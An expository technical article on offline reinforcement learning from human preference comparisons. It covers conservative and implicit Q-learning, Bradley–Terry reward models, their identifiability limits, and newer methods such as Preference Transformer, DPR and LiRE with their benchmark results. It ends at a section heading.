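# Offline reinforcement learning with rewards learned from human preferences, and how reward error becomes value error

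## The setting: a few human comparisons and many unjudged recordings

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The usual version needs two things that many real tasks lack: a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an environment where the program can try things and fail. For example, nobody has a good formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table, and a hospital will not let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

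Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy without a given reward function and without interacting with the environment. It uses an archive of recorded behaviour, such as the logs of a robot moving about a room. People watch pairs of short clips from such recordings and mark the clip they prefer in each pair. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to assign numbers that agree with their answers. The model then scores the whole archive, most of which nobody has watched, and an algorithm trains the policy on the scored recordings. The people's answers are the only information about the goal, so training treats the reward model's errors as correct rewards. The main question in the subject is how much worse these errors make the policy.

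An early example comes from *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), which used an archive of a simulated point robot travelling between random places in an open area. One of the researchers compared snippets of these journeys with the goal of making the robot circle counter-clockwise. The trained policy then drove the robot in such orbits, although no recording in the archive showed them.

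### States, policies and values

The standard mathematical model of a task with many steps is a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ with values between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When human preferences define the task, the theory still includes $r$ as the *true reward*, an unobserved function that the judgements supposedly reflect.

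A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it from a random starting state produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, whose discounted return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Researchers call this number the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

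The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every later one. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ the average over next actions $a'$ becomes a maximum. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ over the distribution of starting states. The *value gap* of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, with both returns counted in true reward.

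A second way of writing the return is more useful for tracing errors. The *occupancy* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Grouping the return by state-action pair instead of by time step turns it into an average reward, the form in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, state the objective:

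$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy spends 30% of its discounted time in state-action pairs with reward 1 and the rest in pairs with reward 0, its return is 30.

Occupancies also let us compare a policy with a dataset. Let $d^b(s,a)$ be each pair's share of the recordings. The density ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^b(s,a)$ measures how much more often a pair would occur under $\pi$ than in the recordings. A pair that fills 2% of the policy's time and 0.1% of the data has a ratio of 20. If the policy visits a pair that is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite, and no reweighting of the data can correct for the missing pair. The largest ratio for a given policy is one form of *concentrability coefficient*, which measures coverage, or how well the data represent what that policy would do.

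### Why a critic overestimates actions that the data lack

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. The data are recordings of a *behaviour policy*, which may have been a human operator, an old controller, random motor commands or a mixture of these.

Many of the algorithms train a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the Q-function. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ they move $Q(s,a)$ towards a target,

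$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

An ordinary offline dataset supplies $s$, $a$, the reward and $s'$, but not $a'$. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that the behaviour policy never took there, and the critic's values for those actions are extrapolations.

The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose that ten actions in $s'$ are all worth 5 and that the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 6.5, and the target uses the largest. Training then passes the excess back to the states that lead to $s'$. A policy that picks actions by their Q-values will also favour the actions with the largest upward errors. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point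 out that ordinary reinforcement learning can correct such an error by trying the action and observing its actual value. Offline training can't make this correction because it can't try the action.

The problem can occur without long horizons or neural networks. Chen and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose average rewards are 1 and 0. Each observed reward includes random noise, and the data contain the good action $N-1$ times and the bad one once. A learner that picks the action with the higher average in the data picks the bad one with probability at least 0.075, however large $N$ grows, because noise may inflate the bad action's only observed reward. They correct for this by subtracting from each average a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times action $a$ appears. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy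 by a low plausible estimate of its reward or value where data are scarce.

When each target contains the critic's own earlier estimates, the excess can compound. Kumar and colleagues measured it on recordings of a simulated one-legged hopping robot by subtracting the trained policy's true value from the value the critic predicted. The excess was about 26 trillion when they used the lower of two critics' estimates, a common safeguard, and 885,000 when they used the lowest of twenty.

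Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b(\cdot \mid s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, so minimising it lowers the highest current estimates. The term with the minus sign raises the estimates for recorded actions. For large enough $\alpha$, the average estimate over the policy's own actions is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value, though the estimate for a single action may still be too high. On the hopping robot, the predicted value was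 7.48 below the true one, compared with 156.70 below for a variant without the term that raises estimates. The proofs cover tables of values, linear critics and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks open. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim to reduce the remaining underestimation by using targets that span several recorded steps instead of one.

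Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, never asks the critic about an unrecorded action at all. It fits a separate value function $V(s)$ to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

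With $\tau = 0.9$, errors where $Q$ exceeds $V$ weigh nine times as much as errors the other way, so $V(s)$ settles near the value of the better recorded actions. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum over actions that the behaviour policy might take. The critic then trains towards $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, which averages over next states, so one lucky transition does not inflate an action's value. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$, where a larger $\beta$ favours the better actions more strongly. On D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, IQL scored 378.0 in total on six maze tasks, against 303.6 for CQL. On nine locomotion datasets their totals were similar, with 692.4 for IQL and 698.5 for CQL. A high $\tau$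 mattered most on the maze tasks, which require joining pieces of mediocre trajectories into a good one.

Both methods treat the reward in each transition as correct. CQL lowers the value estimates of actions that are rare in the recordings, and IQL uses only actions that appear in them. Neither method corrects a wrong reward for a common action. This hardly matters when the dataset contains true rewards, but it matters a great deal when the rewards come from a model, because CQL's guarantee then bounds the policy's return in predicted reward rather than true reward.

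### Two datasets and four steps

The learner has two datasets. One holds the human judgements,

$$D_{\text{pref}} = \{(\sigma_i^0, \sigma_i^1, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is a *segment*, a short run of consecutive states and actions from a recorded trajectory, though in some of the theory it is a whole trajectory. The *preference label* $y_i$ is 1 if the person preferred $\sigma_i^1$ and 0 if the person preferred $\sigma_i^0$. Some versions allow a tie. *PrefO2O* (2026), for instance, uses a third label for indifference.

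The other dataset is the archive,

$$D_u = \{(s_j, a_j, s'_j)\}_{j=1}^{N},$$

whose transitions carry neither rewards nor labels. Typically $N$ is thousands of times larger than $n$. The segments in $D_{\text{pref}}$ often come from the same archive, but they need not. The goal is a policy with a small value gap, and the basic procedure for finding one is short.

Input: labelled pairs $D_{\text{pref}}$, unlabelled transitions $D_u$, an offline learner such as CQL or IQL.

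1. Fit a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ to $D_{\text{pref}}$, so that in each pair the preferred segment tends to have the higher sum of predicted rewards.
2. For $j = 1, \dots, N$, compute $\hat r_j = \hat r(s_j, a_j)$ and store $(s_j, a_j, \hat r_j, s'_j)$ in a new dataset $\hat D$.
3. Run the offline learner on $\hat D$ to obtain a policy $\hat\pi$.
4. Deploy $\hat\pi$.

Step 1 usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one segment to another rises with its lead in summed reward. After step 2, *relabelling*, $\hat D$ looks like any other offline dataset, so step 3 needs no change to handle learned rewards. This separation also holds in theory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adapts a pessimistic algorithm from numerical scores to preferences by replacing only the loss in the reward-fitting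 step. The drawback is that the offline learner receives a single number per transition, with no indication of whether that transition resembles anything a person has judged. The policy does not act in the environment until step 4.

### Why comparisons, and why so few

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found comparisons between clips easier for people to provide than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Scoring requires a person to keep a consistent scale over hundreds of clips, which comparing two at a time avoids. People compared pairs of clips nearly as quickly as pairs of single states, and the clip comparisons helped the reward model significantly more.

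Demonstrations are the other alternative, but they require skill. A person who can recognise a good backflip may be unable to steer a many-jointed robot through one. *PrefO2O* similarly notes that a demonstrator must get each action right, whereas a judge only has to say which of two segments is better.

Each label takes a person's time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. At four seconds each, a person could give 900 labels an hour and would need about 1,100 hours to score a million single transitions. A machine, by contrast, records transitions whenever it runs with logging on. Liu and colleagues note that real applications sometimes have fewer than a hundred preference labels.

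A few comparisons can be enough even when the archive is very large. With 15 comparisons and an archive of one million transitions from a small D4RL maze task, Shin and colleagues trained a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. For this test they computed the labels from the true reward instead of asking people, which removes human error. Fifteen two-way answers carry at most 15 bits, so the million predicted rewards depended almost entirely on how the network generalised. It probably helped that the true reward in this maze depends only on the distance to one fixed target. In a larger maze of the same type, 15 comparisons were not enough to match the performance of training on the true reward. For a simulated running robot with 17 observed quantities, they started with 50 comparisons and added 10 per round, and after 10 rounds the policy matched one trained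 on the true reward.

### From live feedback to a fixed archive

Researchers were learning rewards from human comparisons before they used deep learning to do it. Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their system was *online*. A policy acted in the environment and trained on the predicted rewards, while people compared clips of its recent behavior and the system kept refitting the reward model to all their answers so far. Thirty minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, with feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with the environment.

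This loop corrects the reward model's errors. If the policy finds some odd behaviour that the reward model overrates, clips of that behaviour soon come up for comparison, people reject them, and the model's predicted reward for it falls. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback online stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward. Without online feedback, training risks *over-optimisation*, in which the predicted return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls.

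Shin and colleagues removed the need to interact with the environment, and Liu and colleagues credit them with first combining offline and preference-based reinforcement learning. Showing a person two behaviours normally means executing them, either on a real robot, which may be unsafe, or in a simulator, which somebody must first build accurately enough. With an archive, the system only has to replay recorded segments, and it can use the same archive to train the policy. However, the method can no longer repair itself by asking people about what the new policy does. People can still answer new questions while the reward model is being fitted, but only about behaviour in the archive.

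The four-step procedure is still used, but it is no longer the only approach. *OPRIDE* (2026) adds an initial loop that selects which trajectories to compare, and it adjusts the discount factor in the final training step. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) divides the field into methods that fit a reward model and methods that train a policy directly from the preferences.

Training language models, the best-known use of preference data, is the one-step case of the same problem. Chen and colleagues treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole answer $y$ as the action, and the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on both. People compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas segments from a robot's archive generally begin in different states. No state follows the answer, so the Q-function equals the reward, and the occupancy is the probability of the prompt times the probability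 of the answer. A critic has no later values to propagate back, so an error in $\hat r(x,y)$ counts only once. In sequential control, an error at one state-action pair also affects the estimated value of every earlier pair that leads to it.

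## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Step 1 of the procedure usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

Let $R(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ be the sum of the true rewards over a segment. The model gives the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$ as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}} = \Phi\big(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0)\big), \qquad \Phi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

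The probability of preferring one segment depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the segments have returns of 3 and 2, or 30 and 29, a person prefers the better one with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.73$. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95. One unit of reward is therefore the difference at which people pick the better segment 73% of the time, so more consistent judges correspond to larger rewards.

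To fit the reward model, replace $R$ with the predicted sum $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ and write $p_i$ for the resulting probability that the person prefers $\sigma_i^1$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

and minimising it maximises the likelihood of the recorded answers. A tie enters as $y_i = 0.5$. The gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

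$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \hat R(\sigma_i^1) - \nabla_\theta \hat R(\sigma_i^0)\big].$$

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 and 2. If the person chose the first segment, the loss is 0.31 and the factor $p - y$ is $-0.27$, so a training step slightly raises the predicted rewards in that segment and lowers those in the other. If the person chose the second segment, the loss is 1.31 and the factor is 0.73, so the correction is almost three times as strong and in the opposite direction. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and confidently have almost no effect.

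### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant $c$ to the predicted reward of every step doesn't change any preference probability, because two segments of $k$ steps each gain $ck$ and the difference between their total rewards stays the same. If the network's last operation adds a bias, its gradient is exactly zero, so the labels have no influence on it.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length or never end, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. When episodes can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the program reaches a goal. A direct route of three steps earns −3 and a detour of ten steps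 earns −10. With 2 added to every step, the direct route earns 3 and the detour 10, so the best policy avoids the goal for as long as possible. Both reward functions fit any set of equal-length comparisons equally well. In their grid worlds with early endings, the standard model performed catastrophically until they corrected for this problem, with both human and computed labels. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to a fixed length.

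Comparisons can also fail to determine the relative sizes of rewards. In another example from the same paper, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the higher reward were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would be worth −0.5 and the safe one would be better. A judge who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. Some inconsistency in the judge helps, because the frequency of "wrong" answers depends on how far apart the two rewards are. It helps little here, because under the Bradley–Terry model a person would prefer the safe outcome to a reward of 11 only about once in 60,000 answers, and to a reward of 9 about once in 8,100.

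More data of the same kind cannot remove ambiguities like the added constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable given unlimited data of several kinds, including trajectory comparisons. It then checks whether the remaining ambiguity affects the intended use, since any of the indistinguishable reward functions is good enough if they all have the same best policy.

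### Why large differences are hard to measure

The prize example shows a general weakness of comparisons. When one segment is much better than the other, nearly everyone prefers it, so the answers hardly depend on how much better it is. The preference probability rises from 50% to 73% as the lead grows from 0 to 1, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% as the lead grows from 4 to 5.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect with a factor $\kappa$, which is one over the smallest slope of the link function $\Phi$ within the possible range of return differences. If returns differ by at most $B$, then

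$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|x| \le B} \Phi'(x)} = 2 + e^{B} + e^{-B},$$

where the second equality holds for the Bradley–Terry link. This gives about 5 for $B = 1$ and about 150 for $B = 5$.

The factor converts errors in preference frequencies into errors in return differences. If many people judge the same pair and the observed frequency is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the inferred return difference is off by about 0.005 when the true difference is 1, and by about 0.15 when it is 5. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 answers when the true difference is 1 and about 600 when it is 5.

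Zhan and colleagues prove a bound on the value gap that is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by about 870. This worst-case bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. For segments of 25 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is about 72 billion. Reward models still work with a few hundred labels, probably because many pairs are much closer in reward than the most extreme pairs and because a policy can often do well if the ranking is right.

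The loss puts no limit on the size of the predictions. If the network ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further, so the predicted rewards grow as long as training continues. Many implementations pass the output through a tanh function, which keeps each predicted reward between −1 and 1. This stops the growth, but the choice of function then partly determines how much more reward the model predicts for an excellent step than for a good one.

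### Dividing one label among many steps

A preference label compares whole segments, but the offline learner needs a reward for each step. In the gradient above, the factor $p - y$ is the same for every step of both segments. The network can learn to score valuable steps above neutral ones only if these steps occur in different combinations across the labelled segments.

Suppose that in every labelled segment where a robot presses a button, the robot reaches for the button first. The true reward is 0 for reaching and 1 for pressing. Predicted rewards of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5 fit the labels equally well because they have the same sum. If the network learns 1 and 0, a recording in the archive where the robot reaches out and then stops gets the full predicted reward. This prediction doesn't conflict with any label, because nobody judged such a recording.

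More labels of this kind may not help. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, no algorithm can reduce the expected value gap below a fixed constant, however many comparisons it gets, even though the labelled trajectories cover every step of the optimal policy reasonably well. This holds even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps. They describe this as the first theoretical result to show that learning from judgements of whole trajectories is inherently harder than learning from a reward at each step.

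Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, try to learn the division from the labels. They argue that people do not weigh all moments of a clip equally, and that earlier events influence how people see later ones. Their reward model is a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, and it produces two numbers for each step. One is a reward $\hat r_t$ that may depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$. The other is a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole segment, with the weights adding up to one. The preference probability becomes

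$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \Phi\Big(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1 - \sum_t w_t^0\, \hat r_t^0\Big).$$

In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back. With rewards learned from the researchers' own labels, IQL averaged 49.4 on four maze datasets using the transformer and 20.2 using an ordinary network that scores each step separately. With the true reward, it averaged 58.8. On four locomotion datasets, the averages were 83.7, 62.4 and 84.4 respectively. Most of the transformer's lead on locomotion comes from one dataset, where it scored 84.5 and the ordinary network scored 11.6. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 21 points to 4. The clearest case for a reward with memory is a double backflip, which a one-legged robot learned using a transformer trained on 300 labels. The ordinary network failed, as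 one would expect, since the robot's current position does not show how many times it has already turned.

This model predicts preferences from a weighted sum of rewards, but relabelling keeps the rewards $\hat r_t$ and drops the weights, so the policy maximises an unweighted sum. The rewards also depend on past steps, whereas the policy and critic in these experiments receive only the current state.

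Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, abandon the division altogether. They use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data and makes small errors on data like those it trained on. From the size of the error they compute a score $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of every step in a preferred segment and lowers the score of every step in a rejected one, by maximising

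$$\sum_{(s,a) \in \text{preferred}} \log D(s,a) \;+ \sum_{(s,a) \in \text{rejected}} \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big).$$

The reward is then the average of $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ over the noise levels. If a state-action pair occurs in preferred segments a fraction $q$ of the time, the sum is largest at $D = q$, so an ideal network would score each step by its share of wins. This is simple and stable, but the share depends on which segments are compared, since a mediocre segment often wins against bad ones. Pang and colleagues notice this problem and propose a second version, C-DPR, in which the network also takes a "preferred" or "rejected" label as input and the score compares the network's errors under the two labels. However, the training objective has the same form, so the ideal score is still the share of wins, and any improvement must come from how the network fits the objective.

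They tested the rewards on nine locomotion datasets labeled by crowd workers, using three offline learners: CQL, IQL and TD3BC, which adds an imitation term to the policy's objective. The average scores were as follows.

| Offline learner | Ordinary network | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 72.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| TD3BC | 45.9 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

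The gains with CQL and TD3BC are large, but some come from a few failures of the other reward models. With CQL, for example, the ordinary network scored 2.3 on one hopping dataset, where DPR scored 90.2. On six datasets with a simulated robot hand, C-DPR improved the average from 20.1 to 29.0 with IQL but did not help the other two learners. Pang and colleagues say they do not know why the method beats the Bradley–Terry approach. The locomotion datasets are probably a weak test of a reward model, since DPR and IQL already averaged 64.8 on them with just two labelled pairs.

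### Ensembles and ranked lists

When several reward functions fit the labels, training a single network produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same labels. Where the networks disagree, the labels do not determine the reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that different random starting weights were enough to make the networks differ. They also tried dropout, randomly switching off parts of one network and comparing its outputs over repeated passes, but choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked better.

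An ensemble shows where the labels are uninformative but does not add information to them. Researchers usually draw each pair at random, so most segments appear in just one comparison, and a single win does not show whether a segment is slightly or vastly better. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that instead builds a ranked list of segments. A person compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it has a place. Segments that the person judges equal share a rank.

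The answers imply many other comparisons. If $b$ beats $a$ and $c$ beats $b$, the training data also include $c$ beating $a$, although nobody was asked to compare them. With lists of 100 answers each, LiRE obtained about 11 training pairs per answer. However, the segments are less varied, because 100 answers covered only about 47 segments, compared with 200 for independent pairs.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the predicted returns themselves, so that returns of 3 and 2 give a probability of $3/5$ instead of 0.73. This stretches the differences between good segments and excellent ones. The comparisons now leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, instead of an additive constant, because the probabilities stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. All the predicted rewards have to be positive, which would be a problem in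 a task where finishing early is good.

Choi and colleagues built new datasets because offline learners can do well on the usual ones even with wrong rewards. They computed the labels from the true reward and trained every policy with IQL. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over eight simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Reward model | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.4 | 43.8 |
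| Ensemble, with comparisons chosen by disagreement | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| LiRE | 74.8 | 82.9 |
| True reward | 86.1 | 86.1 |

The ensemble and the transformer made little difference here, and doubling the number of labels hardly helped either one. The transformer's success in the maze with the four-legged robot therefore doesn't carry over to these tasks. The transformer also didn't help IQL with the crowd workers' labels in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, so the use of computed labels here can't fully explain why it made so little difference.

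LiRE's two changes, the lists and the new formula, both contributed. With 500 labels, the success rate on a task where the arm pulls a lever was 50.5% for the ordinary method, 57.9% with lists alone, 70.2% with the new formula alone and 95.7% with both. On a box-closing task, the corresponding rates were 10.3%, 22.7%, 11.3% and 51.5%. Longer lists did even better, and a single list of 500 answers raised the success rate on the lever task to 99.3%. In most cases, training on the pairs implied by a list worked better than training on the full ranking at once with a loss designed for lists.

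One of the researchers also gave 200 real judgements for each method on a button-pressing task. The policy succeeded in 38.0% of attempts with independent pairs and the usual formula, and in 90.7% with LiRE. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one judge, who knew the method. The lists also have a practical drawback, because each question depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot work on one list at the same time.

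### Fitting scores or fitting differences

When numerical scores are available, a researcher can fit the scores directly with a *pointwise* loss, or fit comparisons or differences between them with a *pairwise* loss. Each has done better in some experiments. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the pairwise loss leads to better decisions. It considers the one-step case, with $N_x$ prompts, several scored answers to each, and $N$ answers in total. Both methods minimise a squared error.

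They assume that the true reward has the form $f(x,a) + b(x)$. The term $b(x)$ depends only on the prompt $x$. It might reflect, for instance, that graders score all answers to hard questions lower. It is irrelevant to the choice of an answer, but a pointwise method has to fit it anyway. A pairwise method compares answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, their bounds on the mean squared error in the predicted differences are, without constants and logarithms,

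$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + F R_{\max}}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + F R_{\max}}{N}.$$

Here $F$ is the largest output of any candidate, $R_{\max}$ is the largest score, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the scores, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best candidate, including its failure to fit $b(x)$. More data never reduce $\varepsilon$. The pairwise bound does not contain $\varepsilon$, and more answers per prompt shrink the term containing $R_{\max}$.

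With linear reward models, neither method is always better. Taking differences discards the absolute level of the scores, which is useful when nearly all the answers to a prompt are of the same kind. In a simulation with 200 contexts of eight actions each, the pointwise method did better in every run without a context-specific shift, as long as the data contained at least a few contrasting actions. As the shift grew, the pairwise method overtook it. Lee and colleagues then trained simple scorers on a language model's internal representations of its answers to 800 prompts, with scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, the pairwise method was significantly better for all three. With 512, it reduced the reward lost through imperfect choices by 9.7% to 24.0%.

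Only part of this applies to sequential control. The two segments there rarely share a starting state, so a term that depends on the state doesn't cancel, and the term matters because the robot's actions determine which states come next. The analysis also concerns differences between numerical scores, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Noisy answers and other ways of judging

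The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people err often when two segments are close in reward and almost never when they are far apart. Real judges also misclick or lose attention. Suppose that 10% of answers are reversed regardless of the pair. A segment with a lead of 5 then wins only 89% of its comparisons, and the fitted lead is 2.1. A lead of 1 shrinks to 0.78. With enough labels, the fitted model still ranks the segments correctly, but the large differences, which were already the hardest to measure, shrink the most.

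In a ranked list, one wrong answer misplaces a segment relative to many others. LiRE, which uses ranked lists, still lost less performance than independent pairs did when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the computed labels. On the lever task, it did better with 30% reversed than independent pairs did with none. Labelling more pairs as equal hurt LiRE more. Its advantage shrank, and on a button-pressing task it disappeared at the highest setting. C-DPR averaged 81.3 with 50 labelled pairs and 79.3 with 2,000, and Pang and colleagues suspect that unclear labels are also the reason for this result.

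Random errors are easier to handle than judgements that follow a different rule from the one the reward model assumes. Kim and colleagues had people judge the same pairs as a program that always chose the segment with the higher sum of true rewards, and the two often disagreed. In the maze, for example, people considered which way the robot was heading, which the program ignored. On some easier tasks, the ordinary reward model led to better policies with the program's labels than with human ones. Computed labels are common in tests because they are cheap, but they can therefore make a method look better than it would be with human labels.

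People may also give answers that no reward function can reproduce. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair, giving each segment a single score cannot match all three answers. Choi and colleagues suggest asking about each quality separately and building a list for each.

Knox and colleagues propose a different account of what people judge. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so its summed reward is higher, but most people would probably prefer the second. The proposed model replaces summed reward with *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour:

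$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the optimal policy. The probability of preferring a segment rises as its regret falls. In principle, labels that follow this model determine the set of optimal policies, even without noise and when episodes differ in length. On judgements that Knox and colleagues collected from online workers for a grid-world delivery game, it predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to policies that fit human preferences better. It has drawbacks, however. Fitting it requires the optimal values under each candidate reward function, which are expensive to compute and which they approximate. It also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful in unfamiliar tasks.

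Negative regret is the sum of the advantages $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. If people do judge by regret, then fitting the usual model to unlimited data learns $A^*$ in place of the reward, because $A^*$ fits the labels perfectly. This can be harmless, since the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a policy that maximises the sum of advantages is optimal. But the labels still leave a constant per step undetermined. If that constant is positive and large enough, and the task can end early, the policy that maximises the learned reward again never finishes.

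## How errors in predicted reward become errors in value

The effect of reward errors on the learned policy depends on how they add up along the trajectories that a policy produces. A reward model that learns advantages instead of rewards can be wrong at almost every step and still lead to an optimal policy. In other cases, errors on only 1% of the data can lead to the worst possible policy.

### The value error of a fixed policy

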